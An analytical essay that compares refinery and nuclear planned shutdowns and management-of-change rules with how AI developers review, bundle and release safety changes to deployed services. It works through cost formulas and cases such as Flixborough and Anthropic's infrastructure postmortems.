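# Planned plant shutdowns as a model for safety changes to deployed AI systems

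## Planned shutdowns in plants and updates to AI services

A planned shutdown is a scheduled period in which an industrial plant, or one unit of it, stops so that people can work on it. Refineries call this a turnaround, and power stations call it an outage. Oil refineries, chemical works and nuclear power stations otherwise run day and night, and between shutdowns staff build up a long list of inspections, repairs and modifications that they can't safely do while the equipment is running. Engineering, safety and operations staff agree on the list before the shutdown, and the plant restarts only after passing a set of checks.

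Companies that run AI services, such as chatbots and coding assistants, also have to change systems that people are relying on. Some of these changes are safety modifications, which should reduce a hazard in a system already in use. A developer might train a model further so that it stops helping with a dangerous kind of request, or remove an agent's permission to send email. Developers could make such changes the way plants do, in batches on fixed dates, after a joint review, but with the service still running. No published work appears to argue for exactly this comparison at length, so the case for it has to be reconstructed from what plants do and how AI services work.

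### Why refineries and reactors stop

While a refinery is running, its vessels and pipes carry hot, flammable liquids and gases under pressure, so inspectors cannot enter the vessels and welders cannot cut into the pipes. Operators first have to empty the equipment, clean it, and isolate it, which means separating it from everything that still holds energy or hazardous material. Straker, Hanson and colleagues, consultants writing in a trade magazine in April 2025, list cleaning, inspection, repairs, modifications and upgrades as the work of a planned shutdown, or turnaround. They advise including project work in the turnaround only if it requires the facility to be down. Crews can prefabricate parts and put up early scaffolding in the months before the shutdown and finish the painting afterward.

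Some shutdown work is done to make the plant safer. *Management of occupational health risks during refinery turnarounds* (Molyneux, Bonte and colleagues, 2000), written for the European refining industry body Concawe, explains that major turnarounds often give a refinery the chance to alter equipment that has contributed to a poor health or safety record. Its examples are simple changes: moving a valve to where a worker can reach it, cutting noise, improving the lighting and rearranging the control room.

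Neste's Porvoo refinery in Finland shows how large a planned shutdown can be. In June, Neste (2026) announced a turnaround of about nine weeks between August and October 2026, at an estimated cost of more than €400 million. It expected around 7,500 people to take part, roughly 1,000 of them its own employees and the rest from over a hundred contractors. The plan covered statutory inspections, routine maintenance and improvements to the plant. Neste typically holds these turnarounds every two and a half to three years. The previous one, in 2024, cost about €390 million and took more than 1.4 million working hours, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Major turnaround at Neste's Porvoo refinery successfully completed*.

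Neste made and stored fuel in advance so that its customers would not notice the Porvoo shutdown, which was planned to last eight weeks. Building up these stocks also tied up money. In its July half-year report, Neste (2026) recorded an €842 million rise in working capital for the second quarter. It attributed the rise mainly to larger and more valuable stocks ahead of maintenance at its refineries, with Rotterdam and Singapore also due to stop. The company gets most of that money back when it sells the fuel, but has to finance the stocks until then.

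Lost production may not exceed the cost of the work as reliably as the trade literature suggests. Straker and colleagues write that the lost production is usually worth much more, but Porvoo looks like an exception. Neste's oil products division had comparable operating earnings, before depreciation, of €334 million in the second quarter of 2026, when fuel margins were exceptionally wide, and €135 million in the same quarter of 2025. Eight weeks of earnings at those rates would be about €205 million or €83 million, compared with more than €400 million for the work. This crude estimate of the loss is low, since wages and other fixed costs continue while the plant earns nothing. Either way, a shutdown costs hundreds of millions of euros, so no refinery would shut down just to work on a single valve.

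Most reactors also have to shut down every twelve to twenty-four months so that operators can open them and load fresh fuel, which usually takes a few weeks. The standard guidance is *Management Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Outages* (2006), from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. It defines an outage as the planned shutdown between disconnecting the unit from the grid and reconnecting it, a period in which the owner must buy replacement power to meet its supply obligations. Some outages are for refuelling alone. Others add standard or extended maintenance, and plants occasionally schedule a special outage for major modernisation. Operators can limit the total time off the grid by mixing these types over the years.

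Planning a shutdown takes far longer than the shutdown itself. The IAEA recommends an outline covering five to ten years, a more detailed plan covering two to five years, and a full plan for the next outage, with work on that plan starting as soon as the reactor has restarted from the last one. Refineries plan on similar timescales. Straker and colleagues describe outlines covering ten to twenty years, with detailed work starting two or three years ahead and cost estimates that narrow from plus or minus 50% to plus or minus 10% as the date approaches. Planners eventually reach a scope freeze, the date after which no work can be added without special approval.

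A stopped reactor is still hazardous because its fuel keeps giving off heat. The IAEA therefore treats an outage as part of operation. Throughout it, staff must keep the core cooled, the power supplies available and the barriers against radioactive release intact, and must plan each job around those needs. The agency also reports that well-planned outages improve both safety and performance. This judgement comes from experienced practitioners and is believable, but the guidance does not include measurements comparing plants that plan outages well with plants that do not.

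### What an AI service consists of

An AI service is built around a model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the many billions of numbers adjusted during training. In ordinary use, the service reads the weights to compute each reply but does not change them. The service also has several other parts, most of which a developer can change without altering the weights.

| Part | What it does | Rough time to change it |
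|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how the model responds to any given text | Days or weeks of further training and testing; months for a new model |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions ahead of the user's message | Minutes |
| Input and output filters | Screen requests and replies, and block some of them | Minutes to move a threshold; days or more to retrain a filter |
| Tool permissions | Set what the model can do beyond writing text, such as running code or sending email | Minutes |
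| Memory | Stores notes from earlier conversations and feeds them back to the model | Minutes to switch off; longer to find and correct bad entries |
| Access limits | Set who can use the service, how much, and with which features | Minutes |

Together, these make up the configuration, the exact state of the system in service. Two services with identical weights can behave quite differently if their system prompts differ or only one has internet access.

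The table shows how long it takes to make each change, but finding out what the change does can take much longer. A one-line edit to the system prompt goes live in minutes and can affect every conversation, including kinds that nobody thought to test. Retraining is slow, which at least leaves time for review. The speed of a change is therefore a poor guide to its risk, and quick changes are the easiest to make without consulting anyone.

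Releasing a new version of an AI model has no close parallel in a refinery. The model is a set of files, which the developer copies onto many servers, and routing software spreads requests among them. To release a new version, engineers load it on some servers while the others keep running the old one. They then direct requests to the new copies, often through a staged rollout that moves a growing fraction of users over while staff watch for faults. People who use a chatbot through its website or app usually get the new version without choosing it. Businesses that build products on the model can often choose a dated version and stay on it until the developer withdraws it. Several configurations may therefore be in service at once, some without the latest safety modification.

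### The argument for shutdown windows

A shutdown window is the dated slot that a plant reserves for a planned shutdown. The term can be extended to a dated slot for releasing AI safety changes. One argument for developers adopting such windows is as follows.

1. Some changes to a hazardous process are safe only when the process has stopped.
2. Stopping is costly, so plants save changes up and make them together.
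3. A fixed date makes the departments involved plan and review the changes jointly.
4. The plant can restart only if the changed process passes a check.
5. Safety changes to deployed AI services are like plant modifications in the respects that matter.

Therefore, AI developers should schedule safety changes in shutdown windows.

The risk in this argument lies almost entirely in the claim that AI services are like plants in "the respects that matter". Even if every statement about plants is true, the conclusion fails if AI services differ in one of those respects. The claim also combines several conditions, some of which could hold without the others. AI changes would have to need a stop or an equivalent, and releasing them would have to involve overhead worth sharing among many changes. The developer's departments would have to be likely to fail to coordinate without a common date, and a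 check before release would have to be good enough to catch a bad change.

The analogy is weakest on the need to stop. A refinery cannot run a second copy of itself while welders work on the first, but an AI developer can do almost exactly that with a deployed system. The conclusion already relies on this, since the proposed windows are for a service that keeps running. Defending it therefore requires a reason for fixed dates other than physical necessity.

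How often a plant should stop for safety changes depends on the cost of each stop. Suppose safety changes become ready at a steady rate of λ a year, each one left waiting allows harm worth h per year, and each stop costs K however many changes it includes. If the plant stops every T years, a change waits T/2 on average, and the total yearly cost is K/T + λhT/2. This is smallest when T = √(2K/λh). (Stock managers use the same formula to decide how much to order at a time.) If each stop costs a hundredth as much, the plant should stop ten times as often, and as K approaches zero, it becomes best to release each change as soon as it is ready.

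K is enormous for a refinery. Interrupting an AI service may cost almost nothing, which would leave little reason to group changes if K covered only interruptions. But K can also include the cost of testing a new configuration. Thorough testing takes staff time and computing power, and much of that effort is the same whether the release contains one change or ten. If the fixed cost of a proper review is high, there is still a case for making changes together. Unlike the refinery's case, it depends on the cost of testing, so it weakens as testing gets cheaper. The formula also assumes that changes do not interfere with one another and are all equally urgent. Neither assumption is safe for AI services or plants.

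The claim that a fixed date brings departments together is well supported as a description of recommended practice. The IAEA reports that a project team with staff from maintenance, operations, engineering and other departments has proved the most effective arrangement for an outage. Straker and colleagues want the leaders of operations, maintenance, projects, planning and safety to take part in the approval decisions at each phase. It is more doubtful that the date itself produces cooperation, because departments can fail to use the occasion it gives them to plan together. *Turnarounds* (2018), an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), criticizes many sites for treating maintenance and capital projects as separate events, often with different managers and contractors, even when both happen in the same shutdown. It ranks the failure to integrate the two second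 among ten reasons why turnarounds fail, behind unrealistic targets. It also warns that squeezing more work and more workers into a limited time raises the chance of an accident.

The check before restart is easier to apply to AI, at least in outline. Plants carry out a pre-startup safety review before hazardous material goes back into a modified process. The IAEA cites a nuclear operator that agrees with its regulator, before an outage, which tasks it must complete before it may restart. AI developers can likewise refuse to release a configuration until it passes an agreed set of tests. How much they can learn from a pass is uncertain. A pressure test puts a pipe under the load it will have to bear, whereas a test of a language model samples a few thousand conversations out of an unlimited number.

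So a weaker version of the argument still holds without the opening claim. Developers should release safety changes together, on known dates, because thorough review takes a lot of work and goes better when everyone does it at once. This version is easier to defend, but it relies less on the comparison with refineries and gives no reason to delay a change that takes little work to check.

### Nuclear and other industrial analogies in AI governance

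Researchers who study how to govern AI often compare it with older dangerous technologies, especially nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Many of them are about weapons and relations between states, and propose an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA, controls on advanced chips like those on uranium, or forms of deterrence between rival AI powers.

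The works closest to this comparison deal with safety regulation within one country, a group that Hatz describes as relatively new and quite optimistic. They draw on civil aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance as well as nuclear power. According to Hatz, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues recommend requiring developers to show that certain risks stay below preset thresholds, as modern nuclear regulation does. Ortega draws on incident reporting in nuclear power and aviation to suggest that AI developers decide beforehand which events they will report. Trout takes nuclear liability law as a precedent for catastrophic AI accidents. None of the lessons Hatz reports concerns planned outages or when to modify a system already in service. The review could have missed such a work, since it covered only those that draw on the nuclear domain and would have excluded a paper about refineries.

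Critics of these analogies point out that AI is software and hard to monitor, that it develops very fast, that private companies lead the field, and that it has a vast range of uses while a nuclear weapon has one. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that comparison can still be useful. A nuclear precedent can supply concepts or widen the range of policies people are willing to discuss. The differences also make it useful for showing what will not work.

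Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the failed attempts at international control of atomic energy in the 1940s, worried about drawing lessons from a single case. That worry matters less for planned shutdowns, which hundreds of plants have gone through many times. But AI differs from a plant in two ways that matter a great deal. It develops so quickly that Porvoo's interval of two and a half to three years would outlast several generations of models, and it is software, so a developer can run the old version and the new one side by side. Hatz takes two difficulties from the regulatory studies that also apply to the restart check. AI systems are opaque, and their safety goals can be ambiguous. A plant's inspectors generally know what to look for in a weld, but an AI developer may have to decide what counts as a pass before the release date can be useful.

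## Which changes need a safety review

A developer cannot schedule a change for a shutdown window, or test it before release, until someone recognises that it needs checking. Plants deal with this by defining "modification" to include any departure from the design specification, even one that is small, temporary or purely procedural.

In the United States this is law. OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a rule dating from 1992, covers refineries, chemical works and other sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. (OSHA is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal regulator of workplace safety.) Employers must have a written management-of-change procedure for altering the chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures of a hazardous process. Before any change, they have to address five matters:

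1. the technical basis for the change
2. its effect on safety and health
3. any modifications to operating procedures
4. the time period necessary for the change
5. who has to authorise it

Before the process restarts, the employer must also inform and train the operators, maintenance staff and contractors whose jobs the change affects. The employer must update any plant safety documents that the change makes out of date. These documents record details such as the safe limits for temperature and pressure, the materials the equipment is made of and the design of the relief valves. Whoever reviews the next change can then compare it with the plant's current state.

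The one exemption is replacement in kind, which OSHA defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". A fitter can swap a worn steel valve for another of the same specification without a review. A brass valve might fit the same pipe, but it would be a change. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* mention this switch from steel to brass as a subtle change that staff need to evaluate. They also list revisions to computer programs and changes to alarms and interlocks, the devices that stop a process automatically when something goes wrong. The exemption spares plants a great deal of paperwork, but it only works because someone wrote down beforehand which properties of the valve matter.

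### A temporary pipe at Flixborough

The best-known example of why small and temporary changes need review is the explosion at the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough, in eastern England. The works made a raw material for nylon by passing hot cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, through a chain of six reactors. On the evening of 27 March 1974, staff found that the fifth reactor was leaking, and the next morning they saw a crack about six feet long. Managers decided to remove the reactor and connect the fourth to the sixth with a bypass pipe. The plant was running again by 4 a.m. on 1 April.

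According to the official inquiry's report, the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), nobody at the meeting that made this decision seems to have regarded the bypass as more than routine plumbing. The reactor openings were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. The openings were also at different heights, so the pipe needed two bends. Staff calculated that a straight pipe of that width could carry the flow and withstand the pressure. They made no calculation for the bent pipe or for the flexible bellows that joined it to the reactors at each end, and their only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. The bellows manufacturer had warned clearly in its guide against this kind of arrangement without proper supports. The post of works engineer was vacant, and nobody else on site had the training to see the problem.

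The staff tested the bypass for leaks by filling the system with nitrogen at 9 kg/cm², slightly above its working pressure of 8.8. This showed that the joints were tight but revealed little about the assembly's strength. The British Standard called for a strength test above 11 kg/cm², the pressure at which the safety valves opened. The inquiry concluded that such a test would almost certainly have broken the bypass and averted the disaster. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* reports that calculations for the inquiry indicated the bellows would probably fail before the safety valves opened.

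The bypass held for two months, then gave way on Saturday 1 June. The escaping vapour exploded, killing 28 people. More would have died on a weekday, when the offices were full. Accounts of the last minutes differ. The inquiry thought it most probable that the bypass failed by itself, but *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by the British safety regulator, HSE, says a fire at a smaller pipe nearby may have caused the rupture. Both list the missing calculations and pressure test among the failings.

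*How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster* (Mundy, 2024) discusses Flixborough as a failure of management of change, an idea that was not widely appreciated in 1974. Addressing the five matters in the American rule would have caught the bypass. Setting out the technical basis would have required a proper drawing and a calculation for the bends, and requiring authorisation would have drawn attention to the empty post. Setting a time period would have made someone responsible for removing the pipe. OSHA warns in its guidelines that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent if nobody sets a time limit.

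But a form would not have been enough if the people filling it in had still thought this was a plumbing job. The Department of Employment's inquiry put much of the blame on haste. It accepted that nobody had knowingly taken a risk with safety, but found that the wish to resume production had led staff to overlook the dangers. If they had kept the plant shut for several more days to inspect the other reactors, they would have had time to think about the pipe.

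A plant can also change dangerously without anyone altering the equipment. The CSB's *Management of Change*, a 2001 bulletin from the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes a fire at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington, in November 1998. A storm had cut the power and left a tall drum partly filled with hot, tarry oil, and blocked pipes kept the operators from cooling it in the usual way. About a day and a half later, sensors on the outside of the drum read roughly 230°F, compared with 800°F for a normal full drum, and the supervisor and operators decided it was safe to open. The core was still extremely hot, and six people died when vapour escaped and caught fire.

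Heat calculations would have shown that the drum needed weeks to cool, but no engineer took part in the decision. An internal team had recommended written procedures for partly filled drums after a similar problem in 1996, but nobody had finished them. The CSB concluded that plants should apply management of change to abnormal conditions and improvised procedures as well as to new equipment. The equivalent for an AI service would be a shift in how people use it. If customers start giving an agent week-long tasks when the developer has only tested it on hour-long ones, the service is outside its tested limits even though the developer has changed nothing.

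### Does AI have any replacement in kind?

A developer can specify some parts of an AI service exactly. For example, a computer can confirm that two copies of the weights are identical. Replacing a failed server with one of the same make and model, running the same files and software, is therefore a replacement in kind.

Most other changes are harder to exempt because nobody can work out from the weights how the model will behave. Instead of a design specification, the developer has a record of how the service behaved in tests and in use. A sensible definition of replacement in kind for AI would be a change that leaves this record valid. *agent-risk* (2026), which deals with changes to AI agents, analyses mathematically what a developer can infer from such a record. Several descriptions of an agent may fit its logs equally well but imply different behaviour after a change. The developer can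 determine the risk of the change from the logs only if all of these descriptions give the same figure. Otherwise, the logs give only a range. Even the range is reliable only if nothing else has changed, since an undeclared alteration to a tool, the serving software or the model behind a fixed name makes the earlier logs unrepresentative.

Four common changes show how far the exemption could stretch.

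**Moving the same weights to new hardware.** This looks like the best candidate. The natural specification is that, for any input, the model should assign each possible next word the same probability on the new chips as on the old ones, within a small tolerance. Some tolerance is necessary because different chips round numbers differently. If engineers also quantize the model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory, the weights are no longer the same. *Silent Updates* (2026) therefore classes quantization with retraining as a change to the model itself.

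The AI developer Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip and holds them to what it describes as strict equivalence standards. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure faults that nevertheless made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. A routing error initially sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs, and a routine change to how traffic was spread among servers then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Another fault, a misconfiguration, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

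The third fault, like Flixborough, involved a temporary fix that had stayed in place. Two parts of the software calculated at different precisions and could identify different next words as the most probable, so the best word sometimes dropped out altogether. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a fast method for finding the most probable words. That bug came and went depending on what else the computer was doing, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

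Anthropic's usual tests missed the decline that users were reporting. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a faulty server could still score well. A shortage of tests was probably not the main problem, because even at the initial misrouting rate of 0.8%, a random sample of about 370 live requests would have had a 95% chance of including at least one misrouted request. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and committed to running them continuously on the systems that serve its users. An equivalence check on new hardware therefore has to cover the probabilities as well as the finished answers, under real traffic.

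**Editing one line of a system prompt.** A single line has no specification, because its effect depends on the model and the rest of the prompt. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its coding agent, limiting messages to 25 words between actions and most final answers to 100 words. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After users complained about quality, the company ran a broader set of tests while removing lines one at a time, and one of these tests showed a 3% drop for two models. It withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the instruction reduced quality in combination with other changes to the prompt.

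A developer can require that the whole configuration, including the new line, do no worse than before on a fixed, broad set of tests. Anthropic now promises to run such a set for each model separately whenever it changes Claude Code's prompt. If a model solves 80% of coding tasks, telling a real fall to 77% from chance requires roughly 3,000 tasks for each version, though fewer will do if both versions attempt the same ones. The testers also have to use the same build as customers. InfoQ (2026), a software trade publication, reports that Anthropic's staff had been working with different builds.

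The same postmortem describes a second infrastructure change that was supposed to be neutral. Anthropic wanted to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break by deleting the model's older reasoning once. Because of a bug, the software deleted it again at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews and a range of tests, and finding the cause took over a week. Meanwhile a user, Stella Laurenzo, had analysed 6,852 of her session files and found that Claude was doing less research before it edited code. InfoQ notes that the postmortem does not confirm everything in her analysis, but the symptoms it describes are similar to those she reported.

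These faults show that developers can be wrong about which changes are neutral. Anthropic presented all of them as losses of quality, and they don't show that an infrastructure change has ever made a model dangerous. But a model's refusals come out of the same computation as the code it writes, so there is little reason to expect faults like these to leave safety behaviour unaffected.

**Moving a filter's threshold** is the AI change most like adjusting a plant's controls. A filter typically scores each request for how likely it is to be harmful and blocks everything above a threshold. The specification can be two error rates, the share of harmful requests that get through and the share of harmless ones that are blocked, both measured on requests that people have already labelled. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and raising the threshold lowers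 the share of harmful requests caught from 95% to 90% and the share of harmless requests blocked from 1% to 0.5%. Each day, five more harmful requests get through and about 5,000 fewer harmless ones are blocked. These figures show reviewers the trade-off they are deciding on, though whether it is acceptable depends on what the five harmful requests are for.

Plants let operators adjust a process freely within limits that have already been reviewed, and OSHA's guidelines require a new review only when a change goes outside those limits. A developer could do the same with a filter by testing a range of thresholds in advance on labelled requests. Those requests would need regular renewal, since attackers change their wording once they learn what the filter catches. Users and outside researchers also have an interest in filter changes. An undisclosed change to a safety filter is an update to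 the deployed system under the definition in *Silent Updates*, even if the model's weights stay the same.

**Retraining.** Further training can change behaviour that has little to do with what the developer was trying to fix. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found substantial differences, some for the better and some for the worse. *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates*, which recounts the study, notes that some generated code appeared to have got worse only because its formatting had changed, and that it did better once the researchers corrected the formatting. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that public discussion of the study had confused what a model can do with how it happens to behave. That is a fair criticism of claims that GPT-4 was losing ability, but a formatting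 change alone can break business software that reads the model's output.

The only specification available for a retrained model is a written description of its intended behaviour and the full set of safety and capability tests. Results from the old version can help testers decide what to examine, but they cannot substitute for new results. Retraining, including retraining for safety, is therefore never a replacement in kind.

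### What developers' changelogs record

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, has tried to measure how many updates matter for safety. For *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, its researchers analysed 143 changelogs (developers' notes on what they have changed) from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, dating from October 2023 to January 2025. They sorted the updates into eight types and compared each type with the sources of systemic risk recognised in the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. They found that 61.1% of updates could increase systemic risk, through new features, greater capabilities or wider deployment. Only 4.8% were mainly about improving safety or security.

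The first figure measures how many updates belonged to types that could raise risk, but nobody tested whether each one did. For example, the researchers think launching an existing model in a phone app should trigger a comprehensive assessment because it extends the model to a new platform. Including such launches is defensible, but it guarantees a high percentage because the industry constantly adds features. The percentages are also hard to match to the sample. Out of 143 updates, 87 would be 60.8% and 88 would be 61.5%, so the researchers must have counted something other than whole changelogs.

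Changelogs also include only what developers choose to announce. They would not normally include a routing error or a change in numerical precision, and they may omit small safety fixes, so the true share of safety changes could be well above 4.8%. The sample ends in January 2025, before most of today's agents existed. The study is better evidence that developers routinely announce changes worth reviewing than of how many such changes there are.

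### Whether review would delay safety fixes

If a developer had to review every change, including those that make the service safer, people would remain exposed to known hazards while the reviewers worked. This is a serious objection, and its strength depends on how much harm the delay allows and how much the review prevents. Suppose a fix would prevent h units of harm per day and the review takes d days, so the delay allows hd units of harm. Suppose also that the fix has a serious fault with probability p, that the fault would cause D units of harm, and that the review would catch a fraction c of such faults. The review is then expected to prevent more harm than its delay allows if pcD is greater than hd.

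Suppose a fix would prevent 10,000 units of harm a day but has a 2% chance of a fault that would do 5 million units of damage. A review that catches half of such faults would prevent 50,000 units of damage on average. The review is worth doing if it delays the fix by three days, which allows 30,000 units of harm, but not if it delays the fix by ten, which allows 100,000. The objection is therefore strong against slow reviews but weak against an automated test that finishes overnight.

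Plants respond by varying how thoroughly they review changes. OSHA's guidelines suggest that a checklist reviewed by one authorised person may be enough for a minor, well-understood change. A complex change may call for a formal hazard evaluation and approval from operations, maintenance and safety. The CSB likewise advises plants to authorise each change at a level that matches its risk. There are similar ideas in AI governance. A safety framework text posted by METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes trigger points for either lighter-touch or full evaluations. *The regulation of fine-tuning* proposes a legal test for distinguishing substantial modifications from insubstantial ones. The Future Society wants comprehensive assessments for new capabilities, features and platforms, and simplified assessments or exemptions for minor improvements. It says safety enhancements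 should be encouraged.

Grading answers most of the objection, but somebody has to assign the grade before the review. The managers at Flixborough would have given their bypass the lowest grade. It would be safer to grade changes by features that anyone can check than by how important they seem to the person proposing them. Deploying identical files on identical hardware could need no review, and changing a setting within its tested range could need only a checklist. New serving software or a new line in the system prompt would need the broad set of tests, and retraining would need the full review.

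A change should not get a lower grade because it is meant to improve safety, either. A stricter filter might stop someone from finding out how to treat an overdose, and reviewers won't learn that from the change's name. Reviewing each change separately can also miss problems, even when each one is graded correctly. Anthropic's 25-word limit caused harm in combination with other edits to the same prompt, so reviewers also need to test changes together.

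## Bundling safety changes into one release

To test changes together, a developer has to hold some of them back until the others are ready. Plants do this when they save up work for a shutdown. Bundling lets one thorough check cover many fixes, but people stay exposed to known hazards while the fixes wait, and a fault in a large release is harder to trace.

### The best interval between windows

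The earlier formula for the best interval balances the cost of each window, K, against the harm done while fixes wait. If r fixes become ready each year (written λ earlier), each waiting fix allows harm worth h a year, and the windows are T years apart, the average cost per year is:

K/T + hrT/2

This is lowest where its derivative, −K/T² + hr/2, equals zero, which gives:

T = √(2K/(hr))

At this interval the two terms are equal, so the harm done by waiting between two windows adds up to exactly K.

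The figures below are illustrative. Nobody has measured them.

| | Plant | AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each window, K | $30 million | $0.2 million |
| Fixes ready per year, r | 40 | 100 |
| Harm per waiting fix per year, h | $0.5 million | $1 million |
| Best interval, T | 1.7 years | 23 days |
| Fixes in each window, rT | about 69 | about 6 |
| Total cost per year | $34.6 million | $6.3 million |

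For the plant, 2K is $60 million and hr is $20 million, so T is the square root of 3, or about 1.7 years. For the AI service, T is the square root of 0.4/100, or 0.063 years (about 23 days). The plant's interval is about 27 times as long. The difference in K accounts for a factor of about 12, and the rest comes from the AI service's backlog, which grows faster and does more harm.

These answers don't require precise inputs. An interval x times the best one has a cost of (x + 1/x)/2 times the minimum. Rounding 23 days up to a month would raise the cost by only 3%. Overestimating h by a factor of four would halve the chosen interval and raise the cost by 25%. A yearly window, however, would cost about eight times the minimum.

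Engineers call this problem grouped maintenance and have studied it for decades. *A Review of Multi-Component Maintenance Models with Economic Dependence* (Dekker, Wildeman and van der Duyn Schouten, 1997) gives a more general formula for replacing parts at fixed intervals. The yearly cost is (s + M(t))/t, where s is the cost of the planned work and M(t) is the expected cost of failures, minor repairs and operation over an interval of length t. Substituting K for s and hrt²/2 for M(t) gives the formula above. The review also warns that these models assume complete information about costs and lifetimes, which is hard to get in practice. An AI developer usually has even less information, since it would have to put a monetary value on harmful conversations.

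A developer can also bundle fixes by number instead of by date. Dekker and colleagues describe a result by Assaf and Shanthikumar for identical machines working in parallel. Under certain conditions, the cheapest policy is to wait until the number of broken machines reaches a threshold, then repair them all. An AI developer could similarly release whenever six fixes were ready. This would handle a sudden rush of fixes better, but the developer couldn't schedule releases months ahead. If fixes arrive fairly steadily, the two policies cost about the same, and a fixed date is easier for other departments and customers to plan around.

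Setting release dates in advance adds a cost if a scope freeze closes the list of changes before the window. A five-day freeze would make every fix wait five days longer, adding about $1.4 million a year in the AI example, but it wouldn't change the best interval between releases.

### What a window costs an AI developer

In maintenance models, K is the set-up cost that jobs can share. Dekker and colleagues give lost production, scaffolding and opening up a machine as examples. *Multi-component Maintenance Optimization* (2019) adds mobilising the repair crew, safety provisions and special transport. An AI developer that can load a new version beside the old one avoids almost all of these costs. Its K is mainly the cost of testing the new configuration, plus what its customers spend checking that their own products still work.

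OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks its models went through at the time. Staff ran automated tests on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Experienced model designers spent time talking to the model, and safety evaluations covered malicious requests and sensitive subjects such as suicide. If a model might have dangerous new abilities, OpenAI also tested it for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and used red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people on the old one.

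A developer can easily overlook its customers' costs because they never appear in its own accounts. If a thousand businesses each spend $2,000 retesting their products after every release, K rises from $0.2 million to $2.2 million, and the best interval between releases in the AI example rises from 23 days to 77. A developer that counts only its own testing will therefore release more often than suits its customers. One that ignores harm to people outside the company will instead let fixes wait too long.

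Software companies have long bundled security fixes for their customers' convenience. According to *Monthly Patch Release Schedules*, Microsoft was the first vendor to announce a predictable schedule, and Oracle and Adobe soon followed. They wanted to ease the administrative burden of patching. Some customers have little freedom to accept changes at arbitrary times. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) mentions rules that require certified medical systems to keep to a known configuration.

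### When a fix should go out alone

The formula assumes that every fix is equally urgent. Suppose a fix is ready w years before the next window and removes a hazard that does harm at a rate of H a year. Waiting for the window allows Hw of harm. Releasing the fix alone adds a burden of K, because the developer has to check the service both now and at the window. The developer should therefore release the fix alone if Hw is greater than K.

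In the AI example, delaying an ordinary fix that has just missed a window would allow about $63,000 of harm before the next one. A separate release would cost $200,000, so the fix should wait. A separate release would break even if the problem did harm at a rate of about $3.2 million a year when the fix had just missed a window, or $10.4 million a year when the next window was a week away. At the plant, a hazard discovered just after a shutdown would have to do $17.3 million of harm a year to justify another shutdown. That is 35 times the ordinary rate, compared with about three times for an AI fix that has just missed a window. AI developers should therefore make exceptions far more readily than plants do.

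K should be the cost of releasing this particular fix. Moving a filter's threshold within its tested range might need a $5,000 check, in which case even an ordinary fix should go out at once unless the next window is less than two days away. Only changes that need expensive testing belong in the queue. A third option, besides releasing or waiting, is to limit the harm with an interim measure while the permanent fix is tested.

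Several fixes can together justify an early release even if none of them would alone. On 29 June 2026, Apple released more than 25 security fixes for its phones and computers that it had planned to include in a larger update, iOS 26.6 and its equivalents. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.5.2 and iPadOS 26.5.2* (2026) confirms that the fixes first appeared in test versions of that update. Releasing fixes in a test version first is dangerous because attackers can compare it with the current version and work out the flaws. MacRumors' *Apple Released iOS 26.5.2 Security Fixes Early to Thwart AI-Assisted Hacks* (2026) reports that Apple told Reuters it needed to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to customers because AI was speeding up the development of hacking tools.

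Security Affairs' *Apple Fixes WebKit Flaws in iOS and macOS* reports that Apple had no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws. Apple had tended to break with its schedule only for attacks already under way. Its new reasoning is closer to the rule above, which depends on expected harm and doesn't require an attack to have happened. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Apple Patches Everything (July 2026)* (2026) adds that Apple now says it may publish occasional security-only updates.

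Microsoft's monthly bundle is under similar pressure. *Microsoft's Patching* (Schneier, 2026) attributes its growth to AI tools that find flaws, and quotes 570 fixes in July 2026 and about 972 in September. *Patching under AI pressure* (myITforum, 2026) puts November's total at roughly 1,093 and declares the old monthly window dead. The number of fixes alone doesn't justify that conclusion. If a month was the best interval for July's volume, and K and h have not changed, the best interval for November's is about 22 days, because the interval shrinks only with the square root of r. The stronger reason for abandoning the monthly window is that attackers now exploit flaws faster, which raises h. If h had also doubled, the best interval would be about two weeks.

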